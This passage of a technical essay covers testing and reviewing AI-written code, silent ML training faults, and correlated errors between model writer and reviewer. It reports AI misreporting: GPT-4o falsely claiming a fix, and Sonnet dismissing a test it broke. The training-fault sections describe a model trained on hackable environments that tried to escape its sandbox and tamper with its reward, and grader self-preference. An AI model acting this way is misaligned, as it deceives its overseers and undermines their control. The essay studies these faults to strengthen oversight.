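*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta has used mutants (deliberately planted faults) to decide which tests a model should write. Meta's system starts from a concern, in this case privacy faults that developers had found before. A model plants similar faults in the code, and the system keeps those that the existing tests miss. The model then writes tests that pass on the original code and fail on the faulty version.

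The system examined 10,795 classes and produced 571 new tests. Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. Of the 571 tests, 277 ran only lines that existing tests already ran, so a team that kept only tests that add line coverage would have discarded almost half of them.

In a sample of 381 planted faults (mutants) that people checked, 93 changed nothing in the original code except to add a comment, sometimes describing a bug that wasn't there. These comments misled the model that was supposed to remove equivalent mutants. Stripping out added comments and discarding identical copies raised the share of equivalent mutants recognised from 47% to 96%. A comment saying that code is safe could plausibly mislead a model reviewer in the same way.

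These tests protect against future regressions, but they cannot expose a fault already in the code, because the system keeps only tests that pass on the current version. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen et al., 2026) describes a later system whose tests are meant to fail. A model infers the purpose of a proposed change and lists what could go wrong. It plants those faults in the old version and writes tests that detect them. The system then runs the tests on the proposed change. If a test passes on the old version but fails on the new one, the behaviour has changed, though the author may have intended that.

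This method produced at least one such failure for 7.9% of changes, compared with 1.6–3.6% for methods that wrote tests without seeing the change. After automatic filtering and human checks, the team contacted engineers about 41 failures from its change-aware methods. Eight were real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures in production.

A precision of about 20% is above the 13% break-even point calculated earlier for an ordinary application. Engineers could dismiss false alarms in a few minutes because Meta asked them whether a particular change in behaviour was intended, rather than asking them to debug a test. The results do not establish recall.

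### When one model writes the code and the tests

Suppose the pump has to give 10 mg per kilogram of body weight per day, in four equal doses, with no single dose above 500 mg. A model overlooks "per day" and writes:

```
def single_dose_mg(weight_kg):
    dose = 10 * weight_kg
    if dose > 500:
        dose = 500
    return dose
```

The same model writes two tests, which expect 200 mg for a 20 kg patient and 500 mg for a 60 kg patient. Both pass. They run every statement and both outcomes of the decision, and since the decision has only one condition, they achieve full MC/DC. Mutation testing also gives little warning, because changing the 10 to 11 or removing the limit makes a test fail. But the correct doses are 50 mg and 150 mg, so the lighter patient would receive four times the prescribed amount.

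In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how well tests written by five models detected faults in the models' own code on short Python tasks. When a model wrote tests in the same conversation as its faulty code, the tests detected about 14% of the faults. When it wrote them in a fresh conversation from the task description alone, they detected about 25%. Line coverage was roughly 95–99% in both cases. When the model had the code, adding the task description or asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly helped.

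The better method missed three quarters of the faults, but the researchers had chosen faults that were hard to expose, so it probably detects a larger share of ordinary mistakes. A fresh conversation removes the influence of the faulty code, but the same model may still misread the requirement in the same way.

Once merged, a test that expects the wrong result makes the fault harder to fix, because the test fails when someone corrects the code. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past pull requests from three scientific Python projects and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour. Only 2.4–4.8% revealed the fault, and an ordinary test generator would have repaired or discarded those because they failed on the current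 code.

In one case, the planted fault made a SciPy function raise an error when called with its default settings, and the new test passed only if it did. Of the tests that required faulty behavior, 83–91% still did so at the end of the project history the researchers followed. The researchers planted these faults, so the exact rates may differ for real mistakes.

Leith's results are more favourable. Tests from recent Claude models were no weaker than the human-written ones by the measures described earlier. The two findings are compatible, because Leith scored only tests that passed on the accepted code and checked whether they failed when that code got worse. The two dosage tests above would do well by this standard. Leith's results suggest that recent models are good at writing tests that preserve a program's behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that the models notice when that behaviour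 is wrong.

For the dosing code, someone who understands the requirement should work out the expected results before seeing the program. One example from a pharmacist, in which a 20 kg patient gets 50 mg, would have exposed the fault. For less critical code, having a separate model session write the expected results from the requirement alone is an improvement that takes little effort. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) found that expected results written this way agreed more with the requirement than with the program, although it covered only ten bugs. When one of these tests fails, a person should decide whether the test or the code is wrong, so that an agent does not edit the test until it passes.

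### Checking that a change broke nothing else

Rerunning existing tests is the usual protection against regressions, but it helps only if those tests run the changed code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests that coding agents had opened in Java and Python projects. Half of those that changed program code included no changes to tests. In the merged pull requests that the researchers could measure, existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In almost two thirds of these Python pull requests, existing tests ran none of the changed lines.

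Error handling was the least tested code. In both languages, more than 80% of the new lines in error-handling blocks never ran in any test. In a pump, this code has to stop the motor and sound an alarm when something goes wrong.

A change can also pass the existing tests because it does nothing. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-4o returned the original code unchanged, with a confident claim that it had fixed the bug. Every bug fix should therefore come with a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one.

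Comparing the outputs of a program's old and new versions can cover far more inputs than ordinary tests, because nobody has to work out each correct answer in advance. This is a form of differential testing, which can also compare two separate programs that do the same job. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) describes a tool that compares two versions of a data-handling library and passes the differences to people.

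The pump's makers could run both versions of the dosing code on a million recorded or generated inputs. If a change only tidies the code, the outputs should be identical. If it corrects the missing division by four, every dose for a patient of up to 50 kg should fall to exactly a quarter of its previous value. The author should write down the expected differences before running the comparison, because people can easily invent an explanation for a surprising result afterwards.

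Output comparison might have caught the March fault in Claude Code if the team had replayed a session with a long break and several later turns. The team would have had to compare what each version of the program sent to the model, because the model's answers can vary even when the program has not changed. This method cannot reveal a fault that both versions share.

A team should rerun the tests on the newest code just before a change merges, as Claude Code's merge queue does. Suppose one pull request makes the dose function return micrograms instead of milligrams and updates every place that uses it, while another adds a new use that still expects milligrams. Both pass their tests and merge without a conflict because they edit different files. The new use then produces 1,000 times the intended dose. Rerunning the tests on the combined code catches this only if a test checks the new use.

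A trial release to a few users can reveal problems that no test anticipated, but it is a poor way to find rare ones. If a fault affects one session in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 sessions has only a 9.5% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 sessions. Trying new dosing code on a few patients would also put them at risk. A safer trial is to run the new code alongside the old, with only the old code controlling the motor, and compare the doses the two versions calculate.

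### Flaky tests

A flaky test sometimes fails even though the code is correct, perhaps because a server responded slowly. Even very low rates of false failure add up. If 5,000 tests each fail falsely once in 10,000 runs, independently of one another, the chance that at least one spoils a run of the whole suite is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 39%

A team that tested 100 correct changes a day would get about 39 false failures, and its engineers would soon start rerunning failed tests without investigating them. To keep false failures below 1% of suite runs, each test could fail falsely only about once in 500,000 runs.

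If failed tests are retried automatically and a failure counts only when the same test fails twice in a row, the share of spoiled runs drops from 39% to about 0.005%. But retries also hide real intermittent faults. If a timing fault in the pump makes one test fail in 10% of runs, the retry rule cuts the chance of catching it in a single run from 10% to 1%.

Running the test 29 times and treating any failure as a failed result would catch the fault with 95% probability (1 − 0.9^29). This is too slow for all 5,000 tests but practical for the few that check dose timing. A team should also record every retry and treat an intermittent failure in critical code as a defect until someone explains it.

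### When acting on a review breaks correct code

Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (April 2026) reports an experiment with Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark. One agent wrote the code, a second reviewed it, and a third acted on the comments. The average score did not change significantly, though the review helped with some tasks.

In one task, Claude Opus had correctly fixed the way a browser handled colours, and the reviewer asked only for more tests. Claude Sonnet added them, but it also rewrote the rounding and broke an existing test. It dismissed the failure as unrelated and submitted the code. Running the failing test on the version before Sonnet's edit would have shown that the edit caused the failure.

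Imbue also ran the reviewer on 15 pieces of code that already passed all their tests. The reviewer raised issues in eight, and six of those issues were requests for more tests. After an agent acted on the comments, one of the 15 no longer worked correctly. With so few cases, the true rate of breakage could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 32%.

Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines when it received the reviewer's full explanations and 19 when it received summaries, while Opus changed 11 and 9, respectively. In one task, the full explanation led Sonnet to restructure code across eight files, and the number of tests passed fell from 16 of 17 to 8. With the summary, it changed four lines and still passed 16.

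Letting the agent skip fixes it was unsure about eliminated the most serious regressions. This is a sensible default, but the agent should list what it skipped, because in pump software the hardest finding to fix may also be the most dangerous.

### Test evidence to ask for

The first three items below are usually enough for ordinary code, but a reviewer should ask for all of them if the code could injure someone.

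1. The results of the full test suite on the exact version about to merge, including any retried or skipped tests. If the author or an agent edits the code after review, the suite has to run again.
2. For a bug fix, a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one.
3. A reason for every test that the change deletes, disables or loosens. Dipongkor and colleagues looked at Java pull requests in which agents changed tests without improving incomplete coverage, and found that the agents had deleted 82 tests and added 31.
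4. The source of each expected result, and whether whoever wrote it had already seen the code.
5. A list of the changed lines and branches that no test runs, starting with error handling.
6. For each decision that controls a dangerous action, the pair of tests that isolates each condition, and further tests for the combinations in which the action must never happen.
7. The mutants that survived in the changed code, with a new test or an explanation for each.
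8. A comparison of old and new outputs, alongside the differences that the author predicted.

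## Machine learning infrastructure: faults that raise no error

Most tests depend on knowing what the code should produce, such as the right dose for a 20 kg patient. A trained model cannot be checked this way because nobody can work out in advance the billions of numbers that make it up. Engineers usually judge training by whether the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, falls steadily. The loss often falls even when the code is wrong, because a model can learn despite serious faults.

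Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an extreme example in *Plumbline*. They built Amazon's system for checking training code and tried it on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. When one training framework loaded the model, it swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each of the model's 32 experts (sub-networks that divide the work). The matrices are square, so the swap didn't change their shape and no shape check failed. Training started with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training.

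Results also vary between runs. GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding can make the total depend on the order. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 equals 1, but 10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) equals 0, because −10^16 + 1 is rounded to −10^16. Earlier research cited by Wen and colleagues found that identical training runs with fixed random seeds could differ in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points. A test that required identical results would keep failing, but allowing a 2.9-point difference would let through a fault that lowers accuracy by two points.

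Silent faults are common in machine learning infrastructure. In another study that Wen and colleagues cite, 24.3% of 1,000 fixed bugs in four machine learning frameworks gave wrong results without a crash. The share among all bugs is probably higher, since people fix only the bugs they notice.

### An average of averages

When a batch of text is too large for a GPU's memory, a training program can use gradient accumulation. It splits the batch into parts, processes them in turn, and adds up the gradients (the changes to the model that would reduce the loss) before updating the model. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch at once. In 2024, developers found that the results differed in several widely used training libraries, including Hugging Face's Transformers.

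Suppose one part has 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a mean loss of 2.0, and the other has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The faulty code averages the two means:

(2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5

The correct loss is the average over all 100 tokens:

(10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / (10 + 90) = 1.1

The gradients have the same error, which changes how much the model learns from each token:

| | Short part | Long part |
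|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 | 90 |
| Correct weight of each token | 1% | 1% |
| Weight of each token in the faulty code | 5% | 0.56% |

Each token in the short part counts nine times as much as one in the long part. The model still learns, but short texts influence it too much relative to long ones.

A reviewer could find this fault by reading the code, but it is easy to overlook because the two functions involved each look right on their own. One averages the loss over the tokens it receives, and the other divides by the number of parts. An ordinary unit test could also miss the fault, because with 50 tokens in each part both formulas give 1.5. A test that uses parts of 10 and 90 tokens and expects 1.1 exposes it.

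The same fault can occur when several GPUs each average over their own tokens. Wen and colleagues therefore require the program to divide by the total number of tokens the model should learn from, across all parts and GPUs.

### Serving faults that users noticed first

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults that had made Claude's answers worse since August. The first, which began on 5 August, sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The second fault was a configuration error that occasionally gave very unlikely tokens a high probability, so Thai characters could appear in an answer to an English question.

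The third came from an attempted fix. Claude chooses each token from the most probable candidates, and on Google's TPU chips the serving code used a fast, approximate method to find them. Since December 2024, engineers had worked around a problem in which the most probable token sometimes disappeared. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and deleted the workaround, believing they had removed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this bug sometimes made the approximate method return completely wrong candidates. Turning on debugging tools could also change whether the bug appeared.

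User reports exposed the problems, while Anthropic's evaluations did not, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Ordinary benchmarks are also too noisy for such rare faults. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, and the routing fault halves that for 0.8% of requests. Its average score falls by only 0.32 percentage points. The standard error of a score on n questions is:

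√(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

With 1,000 questions, the sampling error is about 1.3 points, four times the drop. Reducing it to half the drop would take about 62,500 questions. Anthropic said it had developed more sensitive evaluations and would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where test questions would pass through the same load balancer as users' requests.

A careful reviewer might have found the original routing fault, but the later load-balancing change would have looked routine. Finding the configuration error probably required running the software, and finding the compiler bug certainly did, because that bug was outside Anthropic's code. A reviewer could have asked what else the old workaround affected, but only a test on TPUs with the right settings would have answered that. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so comparing results from the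 two kinds of hardware could reveal the fault.

### Faults in what training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A fault in the scoring can therefore affect the model's behaviour long after the training run ends.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that several misconfigurations caused a fraction of the company's training runs to use the model's written reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. According to Webull, Anthropic estimates that the reasoning leaked into the scoring in at least 2.7% of training episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

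Someone reading the change could probably have found the mistake by tracing which text reached the penalty, but a small test would be more dependable. The team could score two attempts that take identical actions, but only one mentions a shortcut in its reasoning, and confirm that the scores match.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was also producing training environments faster than it could check them. An environment is a task and the code that sets it up and scores the result. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that runs them. Its review flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks, misconfiguration, and scoring that a model could cheat. The company returned the flagged environments to use only after fixing them.

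Reading an environment can reveal some of these faults. If the task is to make failing tests pass and the model may edit the tests, a reader can see that deleting them would earn full marks. Running tasks is an easier way to find broken ones, since a known correct solution should pass and an empty one should fail. Other faults may appear only after a model has learned to exploit them. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one.

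Anthropic's human reviewers dismissed some correct automated flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Other flawed environments went undetected. To find out how much harm such faults could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox (the isolated system in which it ran) and was willing to tamper with its own reward. It had not behaved this badly before the training. The experiment concentrated the faults, so it does not show how much harm a few of them would do in an ordinary run.

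### A safety filter that never ran

A safety filter that is switched off can leave the same empty log as one that has found nothing to block. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a filtering gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

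After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company also concluded that similar gaps were now more likely to exist.

Anyone who read the code behind the setting could have seen that it disabled both functions. But a reviewer who read only the change that connected the contractors' platform might have seen nothing suspicious without looking up what the setting did. Testing the running system would have been simpler, because a single message that the classifier must block, sent through the contractors' platform, would have exposed the gap in May 2025.

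An alarm for missing log entries would also help. It should compare the routes that carry traffic with the routes that have recent log entries. An alarm for a sudden drop would have failed here because the log had been empty from the start. The team can send a test message through each route every hour so that a working log is never empty. If no entry appears, either the filter or the log has failed.

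For a log that relies on real events, the alarm needs a time limit. If events occur independently at an average rate of r a day, the probability of seeing none for t days is:

e^(−r × t)

The 1,197 flagged transcripts average about 3.6 a day over 11 months. At that rate, a given day has a 2.7% chance of having no entries, so an alarm triggered by one day without entries would go off falsely about ten times a year. The chance of no entries on three particular days in a row is only about 0.002%. Safety testing tends to come in bursts, so a real log would probably need a longer limit.

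### Rules that hold throughout training

Some rules, called invariants, must hold during training even when nobody knows what the finished model should look like. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault that broke one in 2022, while the language model BLOOM was being trained on 384 GPUs. Each GPU held part of the model, but every GPU also had a full copy of certain small layers, and these copies had to stay identical. A bug limited the size of updates on only the first GPU, so the copies drifted apart. The loss looked healthy, and the developers took 10 days to notice the problem, while investigating another error.

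Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to find and check such rules automatically:

1. It runs example training programs, recording function calls and changes to the model. It stores a short fingerprint of each array of numbers, because storing the arrays themselves would be too slow.
2. It proposes rules from templates, such as "these two values are always equal" or "this function always changes the model's weights".
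3. It keeps the rules that the recordings support and works out when each one applies. For example, the copies of a layer must match only if the layer has not been split between GPUs.
4. It checks a selection of these rules while the real program trains.

In a small reproduction of the BLOOM fault, TrainCheck raised an alarm at the third training step, one step after the fault took effect. It caught 18 of 20 real silent errors, each within one step. Tools that monitored the loss and similar measures caught only two, both in models that had stopped learning entirely. The two errors TrainCheck missed did not disturb the main training process, which is what it monitors. In one, the program miscounted its steps and ended the run early, and in the other, a function saved incorrect weights.

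The checks usually slowed training by less than 2%, and the false positive rate was below 2% when the rules came from five or six similar programs. With fewer or less similar examples, engineers may have to sort through more irrelevant reports. In one investigation that used rules from a single example, 48 of the 100 reported violations were irrelevant.

TrainCheck would probably miss the gradient-accumulation fault. A fingerprint can show whether two arrays are equal, but not that a loss of 1.5 should have been 1.1. If the example programs used the same faulty library, the rules would also treat its behaviour as normal.

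### Small runs with a trusted reference

To catch faults in the calculations themselves, a team can compare a small part of training with a separate implementation. Wen and colleagues run one training step on the model's first few layers, then run the same step with the code from the model's original release. The reference uses an ordinary processor and more precise arithmetic. If g is the list of gradients from the code under test and g_ref is the list from the reference, the relative error is:

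s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

The double bars mean the overall size of a list of numbers. If the gradients match, s is 0, and if they are all eight times too large, s is 7. The system found such an error when a framework split DeepSeek-V4-Flash across eight GPUs. The framework summed some gradients across the GPUs twice, making them eight times too large.

Small differences are normal, so Wen and colleagues measure how much the result varies between two runs of the unchanged code and how much the reference changes with less precise arithmetic. They use the larger of the two as the noise level, and the check fails if s is more than four times that level. In their calibration, s was at most 3.44 times the noise level for sound code and at least 4.35 times for steps that failed because of known defects. This gap is narrow, so a team using other models should calibrate its own limit.

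*TTrace* (2025) similarly compares the values calculated partway through a training step, and uses a mathematical analysis of rounding to limit how much they may differ. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) avoid the rounding problem with TrainVerify, which formally verifies that a plan for splitting training across many devices is mathematically equivalent to the original model. This rules out faults in the plan, but the program could still train on the wrong data.

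Some checks need no separate implementation for comparison, because the correct result is known in advance. Before loading a model, Wen and colleagues set every weight to NaN ("not a number"), so any weight the loader skips is easy to spot. They also train for one step with a learning rate of zero, which should change nothing, and confirm that the exported model exactly matches the original. To test whether a run resumes correctly, they compare its full state before and after the restart. In one model, the count of training steps was wrong after a restart, and the loss then differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run. Repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%.

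Training data also needs a reference to check it against. Wen and colleagues compare every example with the format in the model's official release, including which tokens the model should learn from. For GLM-5.3-Flash, a framework had left out the token that ends a reply, so training did not teach the model when to stop. This error could not show up in the loss, which was calculated without the missing token.

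Comparing results across different hardware works best for finding faults in compilers and chips, such as Anthropic's TPU bug. Like comparing old and new versions of a program, it cannot reveal a fault present in both. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which comparing CPU and GPU results missed 30 of 31 silent bugs.

### How well a model finds these faults

Wen and colleagues also provide some evidence about what a model can find by reading training code. In September and October 2026, a coding agent used their system to check five models on three training frameworks. People approved its plans and confirmed its findings. It found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent:

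| What found the problem first | All problems | Silent problems |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing one part of training with a reference | 36 | 29 |
| Full training runs | 21 | 1 |
| Reading the code, or a trial launch without GPUs | 4 | 2 |

The number of silent problems the agent found by reading, two, does not measure its recall as a reviewer. It was reading the code to set up the checks, and might have found more if it had been asked to look for bugs. The list also omits any faults that every method missed. But the difference is large enough that a team should not rely on reading alone. Passing a full training run is little reassurance either, since at least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that had passed their checks for stable training.

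Reading the code can still find faults that look harmless during training. The agent found the swapped matrices in gpt-oss-20b this way, and a comparison with the reference then confirmed the fault. Reading also helped after a check had failed. The agent traced 50 of the 61 problems to the code responsible by combining the failed run's records with small experiments and the source code.

The closest evidence on scoring code is Anthropic's review of its training environments. It shows that automated review can find many real faults, but Anthropic does not report recall.

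A team can make better use of a model reviewer by asking it to write and run a check for each change to training or evaluation code. For a change to the loss calculation, the check could use parts with 10 and 90 tokens. For a change to a safety filter, it could take a message that the filter must block and send it through every route. As with the pump's dosing tests, someone who understands the system should confirm the expected answer.

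## When the same model writes and reviews the code

Claude writes most of Claude Code and reviews it, and OpenAI's Codex uses one model to write and review code. A model that overlooked "per day" when writing a pump's dosing routine may overlook it again when reviewing the code. A reviewer that caught the same share of bugs but made different mistakes from the model that wrote the code would be more useful.

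### How correlation weakens a second check

Let p be the share of defects that each of two checks misses. If the checks fail independently, both miss p² of the defects. If their misses have a correlation of ρ (0 when they are unrelated, 1 when they always coincide), the share that both miss is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The second term is the covariance of the two misses. A miss is a yes-or-no event with variance p × (1 − p), and multiplying this by the correlation gives the covariance. The table uses p = 20% and the earlier example of 300 serious defects a day:

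| Correlation between misses | Both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches | Defects that escape per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 12 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% | 24 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 36 |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% | 48 |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 60 |

If two checks each miss 20% of defects and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% of defects escape both, three times as many as if the checks were independent. An independent second check that missed 60% of defects would do equally well (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12). When choosing a second reviewer, a team should therefore measure each candidate's recall on the defects that the first reviewer missed.

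Some correlation arises because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose half the defects are so obvious that neither check misses them, and each check misses 40% of the rest, independently of the other. Each check then misses 20% of all defects, but both miss the same 8% (half of 0.4 × 0.4), which gives a correlation of 0.25. Switching to a different model would not remove this correlation if the same defects were hard for that model too.

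### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers have long tried to make critical systems more reliable by having separate people write several versions of a program and comparing the outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

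Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. The versions were individually reliable, failing on about 0.07% of inputs on average. But two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent.

The students did not share code, so the overlap probably arose because many of them found the same parts of the problem difficult. The experiment tested program writing and does not give a correlation for code review, but it is good evidence that working separately does not guarantee independence. Two sessions of one model also have much more in common than two students do, since they share all their training.

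### Shared mistakes among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined two sets of benchmark results, covering 349 and 71 models, and résumé ratings by 20 models. When two models both got a benchmark question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Models from the same company agreed in this way more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger benchmark set and 2.2 on the smaller one, after controlling for other features such as size. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes.

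These results suggest that changing supplier helps, but perhaps not much. They cannot give a value of ρ for the formula, because they include only questions that both models got wrong, and the formula depends on how often that happens.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. Agreement between models from different companies therefore doesn't prove that an answer is right. The sample was small, and one comparison, based on only 12 questions that both models got wrong, was not statistically significant. Some of the questions may also have been flawed, which would make the models appear to share mistakes.

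Both studies used models older than today's and neither involved code review. A team can measure the correlation on its own code by giving two reviewers the same set of known defects. If each misses a share p and both miss a share b, then:

ρ = (b − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

Suppose two reviewers each miss 40 of 200 defects, including 22 that both miss. Then each reviewer's miss rate (p) is 20%, the share of defects both miss (b) is 11%, and the correlation between their misses is about 0.44. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about eight defects.

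### What OpenAI found on model-written code

According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's code reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code.

In the test of different computing budgets, the reviewer found a larger share of the known defects in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its recall fell faster on Codex's code as the budget shrank. A team that chose a low budget after testing it on human-written changes could overestimate how well it would work on model-written ones.

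Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" on Codex's code, so oversight does not seem to be weakening much. That is a reasonable reading of the comment figures, but they are poor evidence about defects the reviewer missed. The 36% does not show how many of the other 64% of pull requests contained defects. The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that comments on Codex's code were less accurate, that they concerned smaller problems, or that people were less willing to revise code they had not written themselves.

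The recall test is closer to what a team needs, but its list of defects came from an earlier OpenAI reviewer, so the list cannot include a defect that every OpenAI model misses. The test could therefore show high recall even if the writer and reviewer both miss the same kinds of serious defects.

The lower recall on Codex's code does not prove that they share one either. Codex's pull requests may involve different tasks, or its defects may be harder for any reviewer to find. A model may also fix the obvious mistakes before it submits its work. Suppose it introduces ten defects, rereads the code and fixes the seven it recognises. A reviewer using the same model could then have very low recall on the three it missed, even though it would have found seven of the original ten.

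To separate these explanations, a team could have two models write code for the same tasks and then review all of it. The list of defects should come from tests and human investigation, not from either reviewer. The results might look like this:

| | Defects found in A's code | Defects found in B's code |
|---|---|---|
| Model A reviews | 60% | 70% |
| Model B reviews | 66% | 64% |

On average, the models find 62% of the defects in their own code and 68% in each other's. Both models reviewed both sets of code, so neither a stronger reviewer nor an easier set can explain the gap. If the gap persisted over enough defects, it would be good evidence that reviewing its own code lowers a model's recall.

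### Favouring one's own work

Even that experiment would not show why a model does worse on its own code. The reviewer might miss a defect because of a shared blind spot, or it might detect the defect but judge it more leniently because it takes the code to be its own (self-preference). Hiding the author's identity could reduce self-preference, but it would not help a reviewer that had misread the requirement.

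Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test of self-preference. Grader models scored records of AI agents at work for safe behaviour, on a scale of 0 to 10. Some of the agents had done something unacceptable, such as misleading a user or giving themselves extra permissions. The researchers told the grader that either Claude or another company's model had produced the record, then compared the scores.

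Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured records labelled as Claude's by less than 0.2 points. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 favoured them measurably, especially when the instructions stated that they were Claude. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the two Opus models as showing "effectively no self-preference".

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 with a clear bias of this kind. The bias was only 0.1 points. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 10 and a team rejected everything below a fixed score, a shift of 0.1 would change about 1% of decisions. But 0.1 is an average, so the bias could be larger for some records, such as a full extra point for one in ten.

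These results make strong self-preference unlikely in the models tested, at least when a label names the author. They do not show whether a model recognises and favours its own unlabelled work, because another model had produced the records in the Opus 4.6 test. The graders were also judging conduct, and a reviewer might treat a subtle coding mistake differently. Removing the author's name from the reviewer's input is still a simple precaution. A team can test whether the name matters by submitting the same faulty changes with different author labels.

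Anthropic staff also checked directly for missed misconduct by spending tens of hours reading records that models had scored. They chose a substantial minority of these records by methods that did not depend on the scores, such as random sampling. They found few important misses. A team that uses one model to write and review code should have people check approved code in the same way.

### Which second check to add

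Running the same reviewer again is probably the least useful option. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 reviews, every verdict stayed the same. If each run misses 20% of defects and the correlation between the two runs' misses is 0.9, adding the second run only reduces the share of missed defects from 20% to 18.4%.

Of the ways to help a model check its own code, starting a new conversation has the most direct evidence. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, models caught more of the faults in their own code when they wrote the tests in a new conversation. Reviewers may benefit less, because they have to read the code, whereas the new conversation in the experiment contained only the task description. Even so, starting the reviewer without the writer's conversation takes little effort and should be the default.

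Changing the prompt has had mixed results. Asking about security exposed the UDisks vulnerabilities that general reviews had missed, but asking for more comprehensive findings slightly worsened Opus 5's performance. A specific question, such as whether the pump can deliver a dose twice, is more promising than a general request to be thorough, but someone has to think of it first.

Prompts can also correlate a model's errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable pattern linking a model's errors on different questions when it drew each answer independently. A pattern appeared when all the questions shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Ali studied benchmark questions, but giving every reviewing agent the same examples could plausibly correlate their errors too, and a team could easily try varying the examples.

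A model from another family should help catch mistakes that come from one company's training. It cannot remove the correlation caused by difficult defects or an ambiguous requirement, and it adds its own false alarms. A team should not choose a weak model just because it is different. If two models each miss 10% of defects and their misses have a correlation of 0.7, 7.3% of defects get past both, compared with 8.8% if each misses 20% and the correlation is 0.3. A team should test the actual pair on its own defects before paying for both.

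A sound static analyser is the strongest addition to same-model review for the faults it covers, because it doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing anything suspicious. This advantage disappears if the model that wrote the code is also allowed to dismiss the analyser's alarms. No analyser will detect that a pump gives a daily dose four times a day unless someone has specified the correct dose.

A person who knows the requirement can notice that. Claude Opus 5's results on CRBugBench also give a rough idea of how much people and a model tend to miss the same bugs. The correlation between human and model misses is about 0.17 with the benchmark's roughly equal split between caught and escaped bugs, but it may differ in an ordinary project.

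For two checks with different miss rates, p and q, the share that both miss is:

p × q + ρ × √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q))

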